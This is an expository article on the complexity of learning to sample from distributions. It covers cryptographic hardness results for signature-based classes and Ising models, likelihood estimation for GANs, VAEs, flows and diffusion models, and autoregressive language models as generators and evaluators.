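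For halfspaces, the 2012 densifier is built on an online learner, an algorithm that receives strings one at a time, predicts whether each is a solution, and then receives the correct answer. The learner must make only polynomially many mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the strings. Kalavasis and colleagues show that learning to sample does not need such a strong tool, if one-way functions exist.

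Their example adapts a class that Avrim Blum built from the tree of pseudorandom values described earlier, with the secret key at the root. Each leaf has a string containing the leaf's number and the values that branch off to the right of the path leading to it. In a tree with four leaves, the first leaf's string contains the value at the top of the right half and the value of the second leaf. Anyone who has a leaf's string can compute the strings of all later leaves but learns nothing useful about earlier ones. A leaf's string counts as a solution if the last bit of the leaf's value is 1.

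An adversary can defeat any efficient online learner by presenting the leaves from last to first. Each label then looks like a fresh coin toss, so the learner is wrong about half the time.

A learner that has random solutions can keep the one with the lowest leaf number. Its generator then picks random later leaves until it finds a solution. It misses only the solutions before the lowest one. With 500 sampled solutions, the probability that the missed ones make up more than 1% of the total is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Kalavasis and colleagues keep only the keys for which at least a sixth of the leaves are solutions, which includes almost all keys, so the generator needs at most about six tries on average.

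#### A reduction that uses intersections

Kalavasis and colleagues also replace the online learner with empirical risk minimisation, which takes all the labelled examples at once and returns the member of the class that fits them best. The learner first fits a set to its draws. With enough draws, this set contains nearly all the target's solutions, but it may be far too large.

The learner then samples from the fitted set. If that set is much larger than the target, the sampled strings are almost certainly not solutions, so the learner can label them as negative examples. It fits a second set to the draws from the target and these negative examples, and keeps only the strings that belong to both sets. With high probability, this at least halves the size of the fitted set. After at most n rounds, the set is only polynomially larger than the target, and the statistical-query method of 2012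 can complete the learning.

However, the learner must be able to sample from intersections of up to n members of the class and estimate their sizes. This is too hard for halfspaces, because the intersection of even two can encode a 3-CNF formula. The older method still works for halfspaces because it never intersects them. If the fitting procedure works equally well when only a fraction p of the negative examples is available, the number of sets to intersect falls to about n/log(1/p).

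#### When every other task is easy

The intersections are necessary in general. Assuming secure unique signatures exist, Kalavasis and colleagues describe a class for which learning to sample is infeasible, even though fitting, exact sampling from a known member, exact counting and statistical-query learning are all easy. They found the construction with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in October 2026.

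A public key and a seed for the key generator describe each member. If the seed produces that public key, the member contains only the valid message-signature pairs. Otherwise, it also contains every invalid pair, marked with the seed.

Sampling from a known member is easy whether the seed is right or wrong. With the right seed, one can compute the secret key and sign random messages. With a wrong seed, one can pick a random message and a random string as its signature, and add the mark if they do not match. A member's strings are also easy to count, since with the lengths used above there are either 2^128 or 2^2176 of them.

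Fitting is easy because the learner doesn't need the correct seed. If all the draws are valid pairs, it can copy the public key from any of them and choose any seed that does not appear in the data. The resulting member contains every draw and excludes any negative examples, since none of them has the chosen seed's mark. But it is 2^2048 times as large as the target, and sampling from it almost never gives a valid signature. A statistical-query learner also needs no secret key, because it only has to classify strings. It can recover the public key bit by bit, and the seed too if marked pairs are common enough to matter.

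Learning to sample from the valid pairs would require forging signatures, by the same argument as before. Intersecting two members that have the same public key and different seeds removes the marked pairs and leaves exactly the valid ones. An efficient sampler for intersections could therefore also be used to forge signatures. An evaluator for the valid pairs remains as easy to learn as in the simple signature class, because every draw contains the public key.

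## Ising models: sampling that stays hard when the parameters are known

Physicists introduced the Ising model in the 1920s to describe magnets. It consists of N spins, each either +1 or -1. Every pair of spins has a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to agree and negative if they tend to differ, and every spin has a field that pushes it towards +1 or -1. A configuration assigns a value to every spin. Its score is the sum of each coupling times its two spins, plus the sum of each field times its spin. The configuration's weight is e raised to this score, and its probability is proportional to its weight.

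In *Learning to Sample from Censored Markov Random Fields*, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021) choose the parameters of three spins so that the spins behave like a logic gate. In the simplest version, the first two spins have a coupling of -1 with each other, and each has a coupling of -2 with the third. The first two spins each have a field of 1, and the third has a field of 2.

| First two spins | Third spin | Score | Weight |
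|---|---|---|---|
| Both -1 | +1 | 3 | 20.1 |
| One of each (two configurations) | +1 | 3 | 20.1 each |
| Both +1 | -1 | 3 | 20.1 |
| One of each (two configurations) | -1 | -1 | 0.37 each |
| Both +1 | +1 | -1 | 0.37 |
| Both -1 | -1 | -9 | 0.0001 |

The eight weights add up to 81.4, so each of the four heavy configurations has probability 24.7%. If +1 means true and -1 means false, the third spin is the NAND of the first two (false only when both are true) in 98.6% of draws. Doubling all the parameters raises this to 99.97%.

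A model with 100 spins has 4,950 couplings and 100 fields, which fit on a few pages, but its normalising sum has 2^100 terms. Anyone with the parameters can quickly compare the probabilities of two configurations, because the sum cancels in their ratio. In the example, (+1, +1, -1) is e^4, or about 55, times as likely as (+1, +1, +1). But the parameters do not directly give either configuration's probability or produce draws, so knowing them is different from having a generator or an evaluator. The weights are not an evaluator under the 1994 definition because they do not sum to 1.

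### A threshold at spectral width 1

The usual way to sample when the parameters are known is Glauber dynamics, which repeatedly picks a random spin and redraws it given the others. Each redraw needs only the ratio of two weights. If the first two spins in the example are both +1, the third is redrawn as -1 with probability 98.2%. The configuration eventually follows the right distribution, but this can take exponentially many steps.

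Suppose all N spins have the same coupling, beta/N, and no fields. If beta is below 1, the spins are nearly independent and Glauber dynamics samples quickly. If beta is 1.5, about 93% of the spins share a sign in a typical draw. Half the draws are mostly +1 and half are mostly -1, and a Glauber chain that starts in one group takes time exponential in N to reach the other.

The spectral width generalises beta to unequal couplings. It is the largest minus the smallest eigenvalue of the interaction matrix, the table of all the couplings. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it maps to a multiple of itself.) With equal couplings, the width is beta. Using the difference makes sense because a spin's square is always 1, so adding a constant to the matrix's diagonal shifts every eigenvalue equally without changing any probability.

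Earlier work showed that learning to sample is efficient when the spectral width is below 1. Risteski and Vuong prove that it becomes hard just above 1. For any fixed bound greater than 1, such as 1.001, they construct a family of Ising models with spectral widths between 1 and that bound. No efficient algorithm can learn to sample from a random member of this family, even given its exact parameters and polynomially many samples. Risteski and Vuong leave open what happens if the bound approaches 1 as N grows.

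The proof relies on the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption, which states that no efficient algorithm can compute g^(ab) from g, g^a and g^b for random a and b. The group must also have a pairing, an efficient function e with e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). Anyone can then check whether a proposed c equals g^(ab) by comparing e(g^a, g^b) with e(g, c). This check makes the decisional problem, on which the separation between quantum and classical learners rested, easy in such a group, but no efficient algorithm is known for the computational problem.

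Brent Waters built a signature scheme on this asymmetry in 2005. The public key contains g^a and g^b, and the secret key is g^(ab). A large quantum computer could compute the secret key from the public key, as it could solve the other Diffie–Hellman problems. The theorem also holds for other signature schemes if verification uses no randomness and signing a random message gives a nearly uniform sample from all valid message-signature pairs.

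### Weights that check a signature

The proof first turns signature verification into an Ising model. Any Boolean circuit can be built entirely from NAND gates. Risteski and Vuong assign one spin to each input bit and one to each gate's output, then add up the three-spin parameters for all the gates, multiplied by a strength w. Each correct gate contributes 3w to the score and each wrong one at most -w, so a single mistake divides the weight by at least e^(4w). If w grows in proportion to the number of spins, the configurations with mistakes have negligible total probability, even though they vastly outnumber the others.

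Extra fields then fix the spins for the public key and force the circuit's output to "valid". The resulting distribution is almost exactly uniform over valid message-signature pairs, each with the circuit's gate values.

Anyone can compute these parameters from the public key, so a forger can give them to the learner along with its draws. The forger then proceeds as with 3-CNF formulas, reading a forged signature from any typical new configuration.

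This argument shows that learning to sample is hard for some Ising models with known parameters, but their couplings are very large. Even the single NAND gate above has a spectral width of √33, or about 5.7. If its parameters were scaled down to give a width of 1, the gate would be correct in only 71% of draws, and a circuit of thousands of such gates would almost never have every gate correct.

### Groups of spins in place of single spins

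In the second step, Risteski and Vuong replace every spin of the first model with a large group of weakly coupled spins. The couplings within a group are close to beta/r, where r is roughly the size of the group and beta is slightly above 1. Each group therefore settles into a positive or negative majority, and the sign of the majority represents the original spin.

For a bound of 1.2 on the spectral width, they use beta = 1.1, and about three quarters of a group's spins agree with its majority. To reproduce a coupling between two original spins, they link some members of one group one-to-one with members of the other, using weak couplings. An original coupling of 1 requires about 160 links of strength at most 0.025. Together, these links can create a strong preference between the two majorities, but they barely affect the spectral width because each spin has at most one of them. The eigenvalues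 of separate groups do not add up either, so the spectral width of the whole model stays below 1.2.

The forger now has to supply the learner with draws from the second model. To make each draw, it fills each group with random spins that have the required majority. However, the majorities follow the first model's distribution only to within 4%, and over thousands of draws this error would produce a noticeably different training set. The forger corrects the error by rejection sampling, discarding fewer than a tenth of its draws on average.

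The normalising sum is easy to approximate here, although it is usually what makes Ising models hard. In the Waters scheme every message has the same known number of valid signatures, and in the first model all valid configurations have the same weight, so multiplying the number of valid configurations by that weight gives the sum almost exactly. Replacing spins with groups multiplies the sum by a factor we can compute to within 4%. The parameters therefore give an approximate evaluator but no generator, as in Naor's class. The usual equivalence between estimating a sum and drawing a sample does not help, because it requires the sum for every partial setting of the spins, and only the overall sum is easy here.

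### Copying the training data or fabricating

The theorem also shows that, with overwhelming probability, an efficient learner's output either carries the same message as one of the training draws or belongs to a set of configurations with negligible probability under the target. Risteski and Vuong call the first outcome memorisation and the second hallucination.

Memorisation here includes more than exact copying. A reader recovers the message by taking the majority of each group of spins that encodes a message bit and ignoring all other spins. A learner can therefore produce configurations that look new by redrawing the spins inside each group. It can also replace the signature, because in the Waters scheme anyone can turn a valid signature into a fresh random one for the same message. The learner for the hidden coin succeeded by refreshing stored draws in a similar way, but it had to preserve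 only one hidden bit from each. In the Ising family, a learner must preserve the whole message because it cannot refresh it, and a polynomial number of stored messages is a negligible fraction of all possible messages.

An efficient test can detect both kinds of failure. The tester computes the group majorities, verifies the signature and compares the message with those in the training set. The tester does not need the parameters, since the public key is the same in every draw. For the pseudorandom pairs of 1994, no such test existed without the key.

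The same test rules out a more modest goal called sample amplification. An amplifier only has to turn k draws into a slightly larger set that looks like fresh draws from the target, without producing a generator. Axelrod and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is sometimes possible even when learning is not. Suppose an amplifier for the Ising family receives 1,000 draws and returns 1,001. If all the signatures are valid and all the messages are different, at least one message is new and the amplifier has forged its signature. If two messages are the same, the tester rejects the set, because true draws almost never repeat a message.

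### Parameters without a sampler, and a sampler without parameters

Giving the learner the parameters of an Ising model makes little difference, because it could have estimated them from the draws. The probability that a spin is +1, given all the others, is 1/(1 + e^(-2f)), where f is the spin's field plus the sum of the other spins, each multiplied by its coupling to this one. The formula omits the normalising sum, so a learner can estimate the couplings by fitting a rule that predicts each spin from the rest. *Discrete distributions are learnable from metastable samples* (2024) extends guarantees for this kind of learning to draws from a region where Glauber dynamics has become trapped.

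Methods of this kind are efficient if the total strength of the couplings and field at each spin is bounded, as it is in the hard family. Risteski and Vuong believe they give the first proof, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that learning the parameters can be easy while learning to sample is hard.

Sampling can also be easy when the parameters are infeasible to learn. Suppose two spins have no fields and a coupling of either 20 or 30. With a coupling of 20 they differ about four times in 10^18 draws, and with 30 even less often, so no feasible number of draws can distinguish the two couplings. A generator that tosses a fair coin and gives both spins the same value is nearly perfect in either case.

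*Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization* (Koehler, Lee and Vuong, 2024) proves a general result of this kind that covers Ising models whose interaction matrix has only a few large eigenvalues, even if the couplings are strong. Earlier efficient methods either required weak couplings or needed a number of draws that grew exponentially with some parameter, typically the total strength of the couplings at a spin.

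Their learner fits the prediction rules and then runs Glauber dynamics from a randomly chosen training draw. The draws of such a model fall into a few clusters, like the mostly positive and mostly negative configurations above. Glauber dynamics mixes well within each cluster but cannot cross between clusters in a reasonable time, so the starting points must represent the clusters in nearly the right proportions, as the training draws do. About k/epsilon^2 starting points are enough for k clusters and an error of epsilon, up to a logarithmic factor.

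This method does not help with the signature models. In those models every message has its own cluster, and a chain that starts from a training draw cannot efficiently reach any message outside the training set. Koehler and colleagues' guarantee for Ising models also needs a number of draws exponential in the number of large eigenvalues, and each group of spins in the signature models adds one large eigenvalue.

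### Models with hidden spins

Moitra and colleagues, who gave learning to sample its current name, studied models in which some spins never appear in the samples. Learning the parameters is then a poor goal, because different models can produce the same visible distribution. For example, a hidden spin with only two neighbours has the same effect as a direct coupling between them.

If the couplings are weak and each spin has few neighbours, an efficient learner can ignore the hidden spins. For each visible spin, it finds a small set of other visible spins that predict it well, estimates the probabilities from the draws, and runs Glauber dynamics with these estimates. Its error is measured in earth-mover distance, the average number of spins one must flip to turn the generator's draws into the target's when the two are paired as well as possible. The learner can reduce this distance to any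 fixed fraction of the spins. There is evidence that efficient learners cannot do much better in general, since an algorithm that returned a weakly coupled hidden-spin model with a sufficiently small error could solve noisy parity problems in which the secret subset is small.

With strong couplings, the hidden spins can carry out any efficient computation, including a pseudorandom function, while the visible spins show only the result. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than getting half the visible spins wrong. To make this failure detectable, the proof limits the target distribution to a polynomial number of strings, but more than the learner can draw. A tester that draws a larger sample can detect that the learner's outputs are not close to any of the strings the learner missed. The obstacle is again computation, because a learner with exponential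 time needs only a polynomial number of draws.

| Ising models | Learning the parameters | Learning to sample |
|---|---|---|
| Signature models, spectral width just above 1 | Efficient | Hard, even with the parameters |
| Few large eigenvalues, strong couplings | Can need exponentially many draws | Efficient |
| Hidden spins, weak couplings | Draws may not determine them | Efficient, with a small fraction of spins wrong |
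| Hidden spins, strong couplings | Draws may not determine them | Hard |

The signature models have no hidden spins, so a learner sees the message, the signature and every intermediate step of the verification. Even with the parameters as well, it cannot produce a new example.

### What this suggests about trained neural networks

Risteski and Vuong present their theorem as a formal analogue of a common worry about generative models, that they either repeat their training data or make things up. They report no experiments on trained networks, but the theorem covers every efficient learner, including networks. A network trained on samples from the signature models would have to copy messages or fabricate signatures, whatever its architecture, and adding a polynomial amount of data or computing time would not help.

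There is reason to doubt that ordinary data resemble these models, because the proof's bound on the number of spins grows roughly as the twelfth power of the size of the verification circuit. For a circuit with 1,000 spins, far smaller than a real one, the bound would be about 10^36.

Only someone with the secret key could also supply the training data. A magnet with these couplings could not settle into the target distribution in any reasonable time from an easily prepared starting state, because simulating it would then forge signatures. A learner fails because the process that generated the data used a secret that no efficient algorithm can recover from the draws or the parameters.

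Some real text is computationally hard to sample. If a web page contains a digitally signed message, a language model trained on the page can repeat the signature or write a string that looks like one, but it cannot sign a new message with the same key. Such strings make up a tiny part of what people write. This kind of hardness need not be the reason a language model invents a reference to a book, since a library catalogue would be enough to find a real one.

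## GANs, flows and diffusion models: sampling with and without a likelihood

Neural networks that generate images differ in whether they can also compute the probability of an image. In *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016) distinguish prescribed models, which give a formula for the probability of an outcome, from implicit models, which give only a procedure for producing outcomes. They take this distinction from Diggle and Gratton (1984). A weather simulator is an implicit model because its designer specifies how the weather evolves, not how probable each outcome is. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls models with a formula "explicit density" models, and "explicit" has become the usual opposite of "implicit". *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) points out that some models are both, because they have a formula and are easy to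 sample.

These models treat an image as a list of real numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. The likelihood is then a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed 1.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator network G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator network D takes an image and estimates the probability that it is real. Training pits them against each other over the quantity

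average over real images of log D(x) + average over z of log(1 - D(G(z))),

which D tries to raise and G tries to lower.

This formula never uses the probability of an image under G. Computing that probability would require finding every z that produces the image, much like counting the inputs of a circuit that yield a given output. Another problem arises when z is shorter than the image. If 50 random numbers determine 784 pixels, the possible outputs form a surface with no volume in the space of images. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) note in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* that the density at any point is then either zero or infinite.

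For an ideal discriminator D, D(x)/(1 - D(x)) is the density of real images at x divided by the density of generated ones. If D(x) = 0.8, for example, real images are four times as dense at x as generated ones. This ratio does not give either density separately. If the generator G became perfect, D would return 1/2 for every image, whether common or rare.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also feeds random numbers z through a network, called the decoder, but then adds noise to the result. Every image therefore has a positive density, p(x), which is the average of p(x|z) over all z. This average is usually infeasible to compute. A second network, the encoder, takes an image and proposes a distribution q for the values of z that could have produced it. Training maximises

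average over q of log p(x|z) - KL divergence of q from p(z),

which is never larger than log p(x). The shortfall is the KL divergence between q and the true distribution of z given x.

Suppose z is a fair coin, and the image has probability 0.1 if z is 0 and 0.3 if z is 1. The image's true probability is then 0.2, and given the image, z is 1 with probability 0.75. If the encoder instead gives z = 1 a probability of 0.5, the bound is the average of log2 0.1 and log2 0.3, or -2.529 bits, while log2 0.2 is -2.322. The gap of 0.2075 bits equals the KL divergence between the fair coin and the biased coin at the start of this article. From the bound alone, we would know only that the image's probability is at least 0.173.

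### Normalising flows

A normalising flow uses an invertible network, so exactly one z leads to each image. Its density follows from the change-of-variables formula, which in one dimension is

p(x) = p(z) / |dx/dz|.

For example, let z follow the standard bell curve and let x = e^z. The outcome x = 2 comes from z = 0.693, where the bell curve has density 0.314. The map stretches lengths by a factor of 2 there, which spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density of x is 0.157. The outcome x = 0.5 comes from z = -0.693, where the bell curve has the same density, but the map halves lengths there, so the density of x is 0.627.

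With many dimensions, the stretch factor is the determinant of a matrix of derivatives. For 3,072 numbers, a general method needs on the order of 3,072^3, or 29 billion, operations. Designers of flows therefore use layers whose determinants are quick to compute. A coupling layer, for example, leaves half the numbers unchanged and uses them to choose how to scale and shift the other half. Its determinant is the product of the scales, and the log-determinants of successive layers add up. Tewari notes that requiring layers to be invertible can limit what the network can express. Invertibility also forces z to be as long as the image.

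### Diffusion models

Training a diffusion model involves adding increasing amounts of noise to images and teaching a network to predict the noise. The model draws a sample by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually, typically over hundreds of passes through the network. The network in effect learns the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images, which points in the direction that increases a noisy image's probability density fastest.

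Like a VAE, a diffusion model has a lower bound on its likelihood, with the fixed noising process in place of the encoder. The bound adds up the errors of the noise predictions, each with a particular weight. Training usually drops these weights, so it no longer maximises the bound, but one can still compute it afterwards.

A differential equation gives an estimate instead of a bound. Suppose the noising process turns an image x into e^(-t)·x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 - e^(-2t) by time t. If s_t is the score at time t, the equation

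dx/dt = -x - s_t(x)

moves images smoothly towards noise and gives the same distribution at each time as the random process. It therefore acts as a flow with infinitely many thin layers. The log-density of an image is the log-density of the noise at the end of its path plus the accumulated rate of expansion along the path. If the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 2, for example, the path takes each x to x/2 and the accumulated expansion is -ln 2, as the change-of-variables formula would give.

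The rate of expansion is the sum of one derivative for each number in the image. For a 32 by 32 colour image and a path of 100 steps, computing the sum exactly would take about 300,000 derivative calculations. Estimating it along a random direction takes only one calculation per step, but the result is noisy. The computed probability is for the distribution that the equation produces, which matches the usual random sampler's distribution only if the scores are exact.

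*DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general guarantee using another identity. Under this identity, an image's log-likelihood depends only on the error an ideal denoiser makes in restoring noisy copies of the image, added up over all noise levels. The smaller the total error, the more probable the image. An evaluator can therefore estimate the log-likelihood by adding noise to the image at random levels, running the denoising network on each copy and averaging the errors.

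For an error of epsilon in the log-density, the guarantee requires a number of network runs that grows as d^2/epsilon^2, where d is the number of values in the image. With d = 3,072, d^2 is about 9.4 million. For the corresponding sampling guarantee, the number of runs grows only as d, although the error is measured in total variation distance. The resulting evaluator is also looser than the 1994 kind, because it may be wrong on a small fraction of draws and its values need not add up to 1. Chewi and colleagues leave open whether accurate scores can yield a proper density.

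| Model | Cost of a draw | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | One pass | None directly |
| VAE | One pass | Lower bound |
| Normalising flow | One pass | Exact |
| Diffusion model | Often hundreds of passes | Lower bound, or an estimate from many further passes |

A GAN's lack of a likelihood is a design choice. Goodfellow notes that GANs can be designed to provide both samples and densities, and an invertible generator would do so. By contrast, circuits of OR gates provably have no small exact evaluator, under a standard assumption. A large enough network can imitate such a circuit, so no efficient method is likely to evaluate every generator network exactly. But nobody has proved that this applies to networks trained on photographs. Even if it did, the obstacle would concern the learner's hypothesis and not its target, since a flow could be trained on the same photographs.

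### Estimating a GAN's likelihood from outside

In 2016, Wu and colleagues measured the likelihoods of GANs by adding Gaussian noise to their output. The density of an image x is then an average over all z, as in a VAE. The standard way to estimate it was to generate many images and measure how close they were to x, a method called kernel density or Parzen window estimation. When images have hundreds of pixels, even a million samples may include none close enough to x.

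Annealed importance sampling starts with a random z and gradually moves it toward values that fit x, taking 10,000 small steps in this study. The distribution for z at each step is proportional to p(z) × p(x|z)^beta, with beta rising from 0 to 1. Each time beta rises, the method multiplies a running weight by p(x|z) raised to the size of the increase, then adjusts z to suit the new distribution. The final weight equals p(x) on average, but its logarithm tends to be too low, so the method gives a lower bound on log p(x).

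Wu and colleagues checked the accuracy on images generated by the models, because the z behind each image is known and running the procedure backwards from it gives an upper bound. The upper and lower bounds were less than 2 nats apart for five of the six models and about 10 nats apart for the sixth. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) This does not guarantee the same accuracy on real images.

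The models were GANs, VAEs and moment matching networks (samplers trained to reproduce statistical averages of the data). All were trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The table gives the average log-likelihood of test images in nats.

| Model | Length of z | Annealed importance sampling | Kernel density estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 50 | 991 | 351 |
| VAE | 10 | 705 | 409 |
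| GAN | 50 | 627 | 300 |
| GAN | 10 | 329 | 260 |
| Moment matching network | 50 | 593 | 277 |
| Moment matching network | 10 | 347 | 263 |

Wu and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the digits from the two GANs, although the models' likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats. The kernel estimates ranked the two VAEs in the wrong order. The encoder's bound was also inaccurate. For the larger VAE, a refined version of it was 826 nats, 165 nats below the estimate from annealed importance sampling.

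The results also contradicted the suspicion that GANs memorise their training images. The larger GAN scored only 21 nats better on training images than on test images, compared with 307 for the larger VAE. The GAN under-represented parts of the data, and a sample of 100 digits contained 37 ones and only one two. But producing a digit ten times too rarely lowers the log-likelihood of images of that digit by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so this cannot explain a deficit of 364 nats. A finer test found some training images that the GANs could not reproduce well from any z.

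These figures are for a GAN with added noise, and they depend on the choice of noise. *Entropic GANs meet VAEs* (2018) argues that Gaussian noise may be unsuitable for high-dimensional data, and derives a lower bound on the likelihood for one type of GAN. Wu and colleagues had found that allowing for non-Gaussian noise improved every model but did not explain the gap between the VAEs and the other models.

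GANs later produced far better images without closing this gap. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (Friedman and Weiss, 2024) applied the same method to StyleGAN-XL trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. StyleGAN-XL's Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images, was 1.88, better than the 2.92 of the diffusion model DDPM++. But its log-likelihood was -7.27 bits per number, against -2.99 for DDPM++. A model that gave all 256 possible values of each number equal probability would score -8. The GAN's figure is a lower bound estimated with only 500 annealing steps, so its true log-likelihood may be somewhat better.

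Friedman and Weiss also found that GANs tend to give higher densities to images unlike their training data, especially images with large flat areas. A GAN trained on herons generated only herons, yet it could reproduce pictures of a single colour better than pictures of herons. According to Tewari, diffusion models have since matched or surpassed GANs in image quality while keeping a likelihood-based training method.

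### Why good samples and good likelihoods can come apart

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a model that outputs white noise 99% of the time and otherwise draws from an excellent image model with density p. Almost all its samples are useless. Yet its density is at least 0.01·p(x) for every image x, so its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, below that of the excellent model. On CIFAR-10, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a loss of 4.61 nats is about 0.002 bits per number, too small to show up in the figures above.

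Conversely, a model that replays stored training images with imperceptible noise produces convincing samples but has a very poor likelihood on new images. If this model replaces the white noise in the mixture, 99% of the samples look real and the likelihood still falls by at most 4.61 nats. Sample quality therefore can't be used to judge likelihood, or likelihood to judge sample quality. Kernel density estimates can be a worse measure than either. In the comparison by Theis and colleagues, a simple model made by clustering MNIST digits scored higher than real digits, at 313 nats against 243.

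This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which guarantees a small total variation distance when the KL divergence is small. The inequality gives no information once the KL divergence exceeds about 2.9 bits, because its bound is then above 1, the maximum total variation distance. The mixture with white noise has a KL divergence of up to 6.64 bits from p and would fail the 1994 definition for any small epsilon. Image models are compared at KL divergences too large for the guarantee to apply.

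### Fast samplers and diffusion models of text

A diffusion model needs hundreds of passes for each draw, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. One is to train a student network to cover many steps in a single pass. If that pass goes all the way from noise to image, the student resembles a GAN's generator and no longer has the differential equation that supplied the likelihood.

The student can still provide a likelihood if its jump is an invertible map whose Jacobian determinant is easy to compute, as in a flow. It can also learn to predict the total expansion over the jump, using the original model's longer calculation as training data. In that case, the likelihood is a network's prediction and may not match the distribution the student samples from.

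Diffusion models of text usually hide tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. The network learns to fill in the hidden tokens, and the sampler starts with every token hidden. If the sampler reveals tokens one at a time in random order, the probability of a text is an average over all possible orders, about 10^158 for 100 tokens. An autoregressive model avoids this average by using one fixed order.

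The training objective averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives only a lower bound. Suppose a text of two tokens has probability 0.2 in one order and 0.05 in the other. Its true probability is 0.125, but averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives 0.1. Sampling several orders and averaging the probabilities tightens the bound but takes more passes. Samplers often reveal several tokens at once to save time, which changes the distribution again. Chewi and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee for evaluators extends to discrete data such as text.

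### When the score is hard to learn

Diffusion models sample well if their scores are accurate, but for some distributions no efficient algorithm can learn the scores. Song (2024), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, proves this for Gaussian pancakes, assuming that the learning with errors problem is hard. A Gaussian pancake looks like an ordinary Gaussian in every direction except a secret one, along which the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. In 100 dimensions, the layers might be an eighth of a standard deviation apart. Under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish samples of a Gaussian pancake from ordinary Gaussian samples.

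A tester with accurate scores could distinguish the pancakes from a standard Gaussian. The Gaussian's score at x is -x at every noise level, so the tester can compare the learned scores with -x at random Gaussian points. If they nearly agreed at every level, a diffusion sampler using the learned scores would produce nearly Gaussian draws. But if the scores were also accurate for the pancakes, the same sampler would produce pancakes, whose total variation distance from the Gaussian is more than 1/2. Accurate scores for the pancakes must therefore differ from -x by enough for the tester to detect at some noise level.

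As with noisy parity, the only difficulty is searching for the secret direction. A common type of network can represent the score efficiently, and a learner with unlimited time could find the direction from a polynomial number of draws.

Chewi and colleagues reach a similar result through evaluators. They show that even their looser kind of evaluator would distinguish certain mixtures of Gaussians from a single Gaussian, so such an evaluator is hard to learn if learning with errors is hard. Accurate scores would provide one, so they are also hard to learn under the same assumption. The result covers mixtures whose number of components grows as any fixed positive power of the dimension. It applies only to very accurate scores, with an error of about 1/√(d log d), whereas Song's proof also applies to errors as large as a constant times 1/√(log d).

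Neither proof shows that generators are hard to learn. A generator used as a black box only supplies more draws, and even unlimited perfect draws would not help an efficient algorithm detect the layers. Song points out that, as with the pseudorandom pairs of 1994, a learner could pass every efficient test that does not use the secret. Here it could do so by outputting ordinary Gaussian draws. A diffusion model that had learned the pancakes would reveal more than its draws do, because anyone able to inspect the network could obtain its scores.

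These results therefore limit evaluators and the training of diffusion models, but not necessarily other ways of learning to sample. Chewi and colleagues list the hardness of learning a generator for Gaussian mixtures as an open problem, and it remains open. Risteski and Vuong answer the corresponding question for Ising models, where every efficient learner fails on their signature construction.

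## Language models that predict one token at a time

Almost all large language models are autoregressive, meaning that the network takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a tiny model generates texts of two tokens. The first token is "the" with probability 0.6 or "a" with probability 0.4. After "the", the second is "cat" with probability 0.7 or "dog" with probability 0.3. After "a", it is "cat" with probability 0.2 or "dog" with probability 0.8.

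To draw a text, we pick the first token at random with these probabilities, feed it back into the model and pick the second. To compute the probability of "a dog", we multiply 0.4 by 0.8 and get 0.32. The other three texts have probabilities 0.42, 0.18 and 0.08, and all four add up to 1. This is the chain rule of probability, and it works for texts of any length. Because the probabilities sum to 1 at each step, we don't have to add up the weights of all possible texts, as we would with an Ising model.

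An autoregressive model is therefore both a generator and an evaluator of its own distribution. Evaluating a text is faster than generating one. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) point out in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that a typical model gives the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a finished text in a single pass. Generating a text takes one pass per token, because each token depends on the ones before it.

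The rule for picking tokens also affects the distribution. Tewari lists several common rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the tiny model would output "the cat" every time, although the chain rule gives that text a probability of 0.42. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. An evaluator still computes exact probabilities under such a rule if it makes the same adjustment at every step.

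An autoregressive model provides both a generator and an evaluator for its own distribution, but not necessarily for the distribution that produced the training text. A learner that outputs such a model must fail on any class for which either a generator or an evaluator is hard to learn. For the hidden coin class, for example, an efficient learner can output a good generator for every member, but not a good autoregressive model, because that would also be a good evaluator.

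### Counting solutions and sampling them

If the target is uniform over a set of strings, the probability of each next bit is a ratio of two counts. The formula (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3) from the section on OR gates has five satisfying assignments. Setting x1 to 1 satisfies the first clause and leaves the smaller formula (x2 or x3), which has three. Setting x1 to 0 forces x2 to be 1 and leaves x3 free, which gives the other two. Satisfiability is called self-reducible because fixing a variable always leaves a smaller instance of the same problem.

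*Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) proved that for self-reducible problems, an efficient method for approximate counting gives an efficient method for nearly uniform sampling, and vice versa. *Relationship between Counting and Sampling* (Vigoda, 2006) proves both directions for matchings, which are sets of edges in a graph that share no endpoints. The same arguments work for satisfying assignments.

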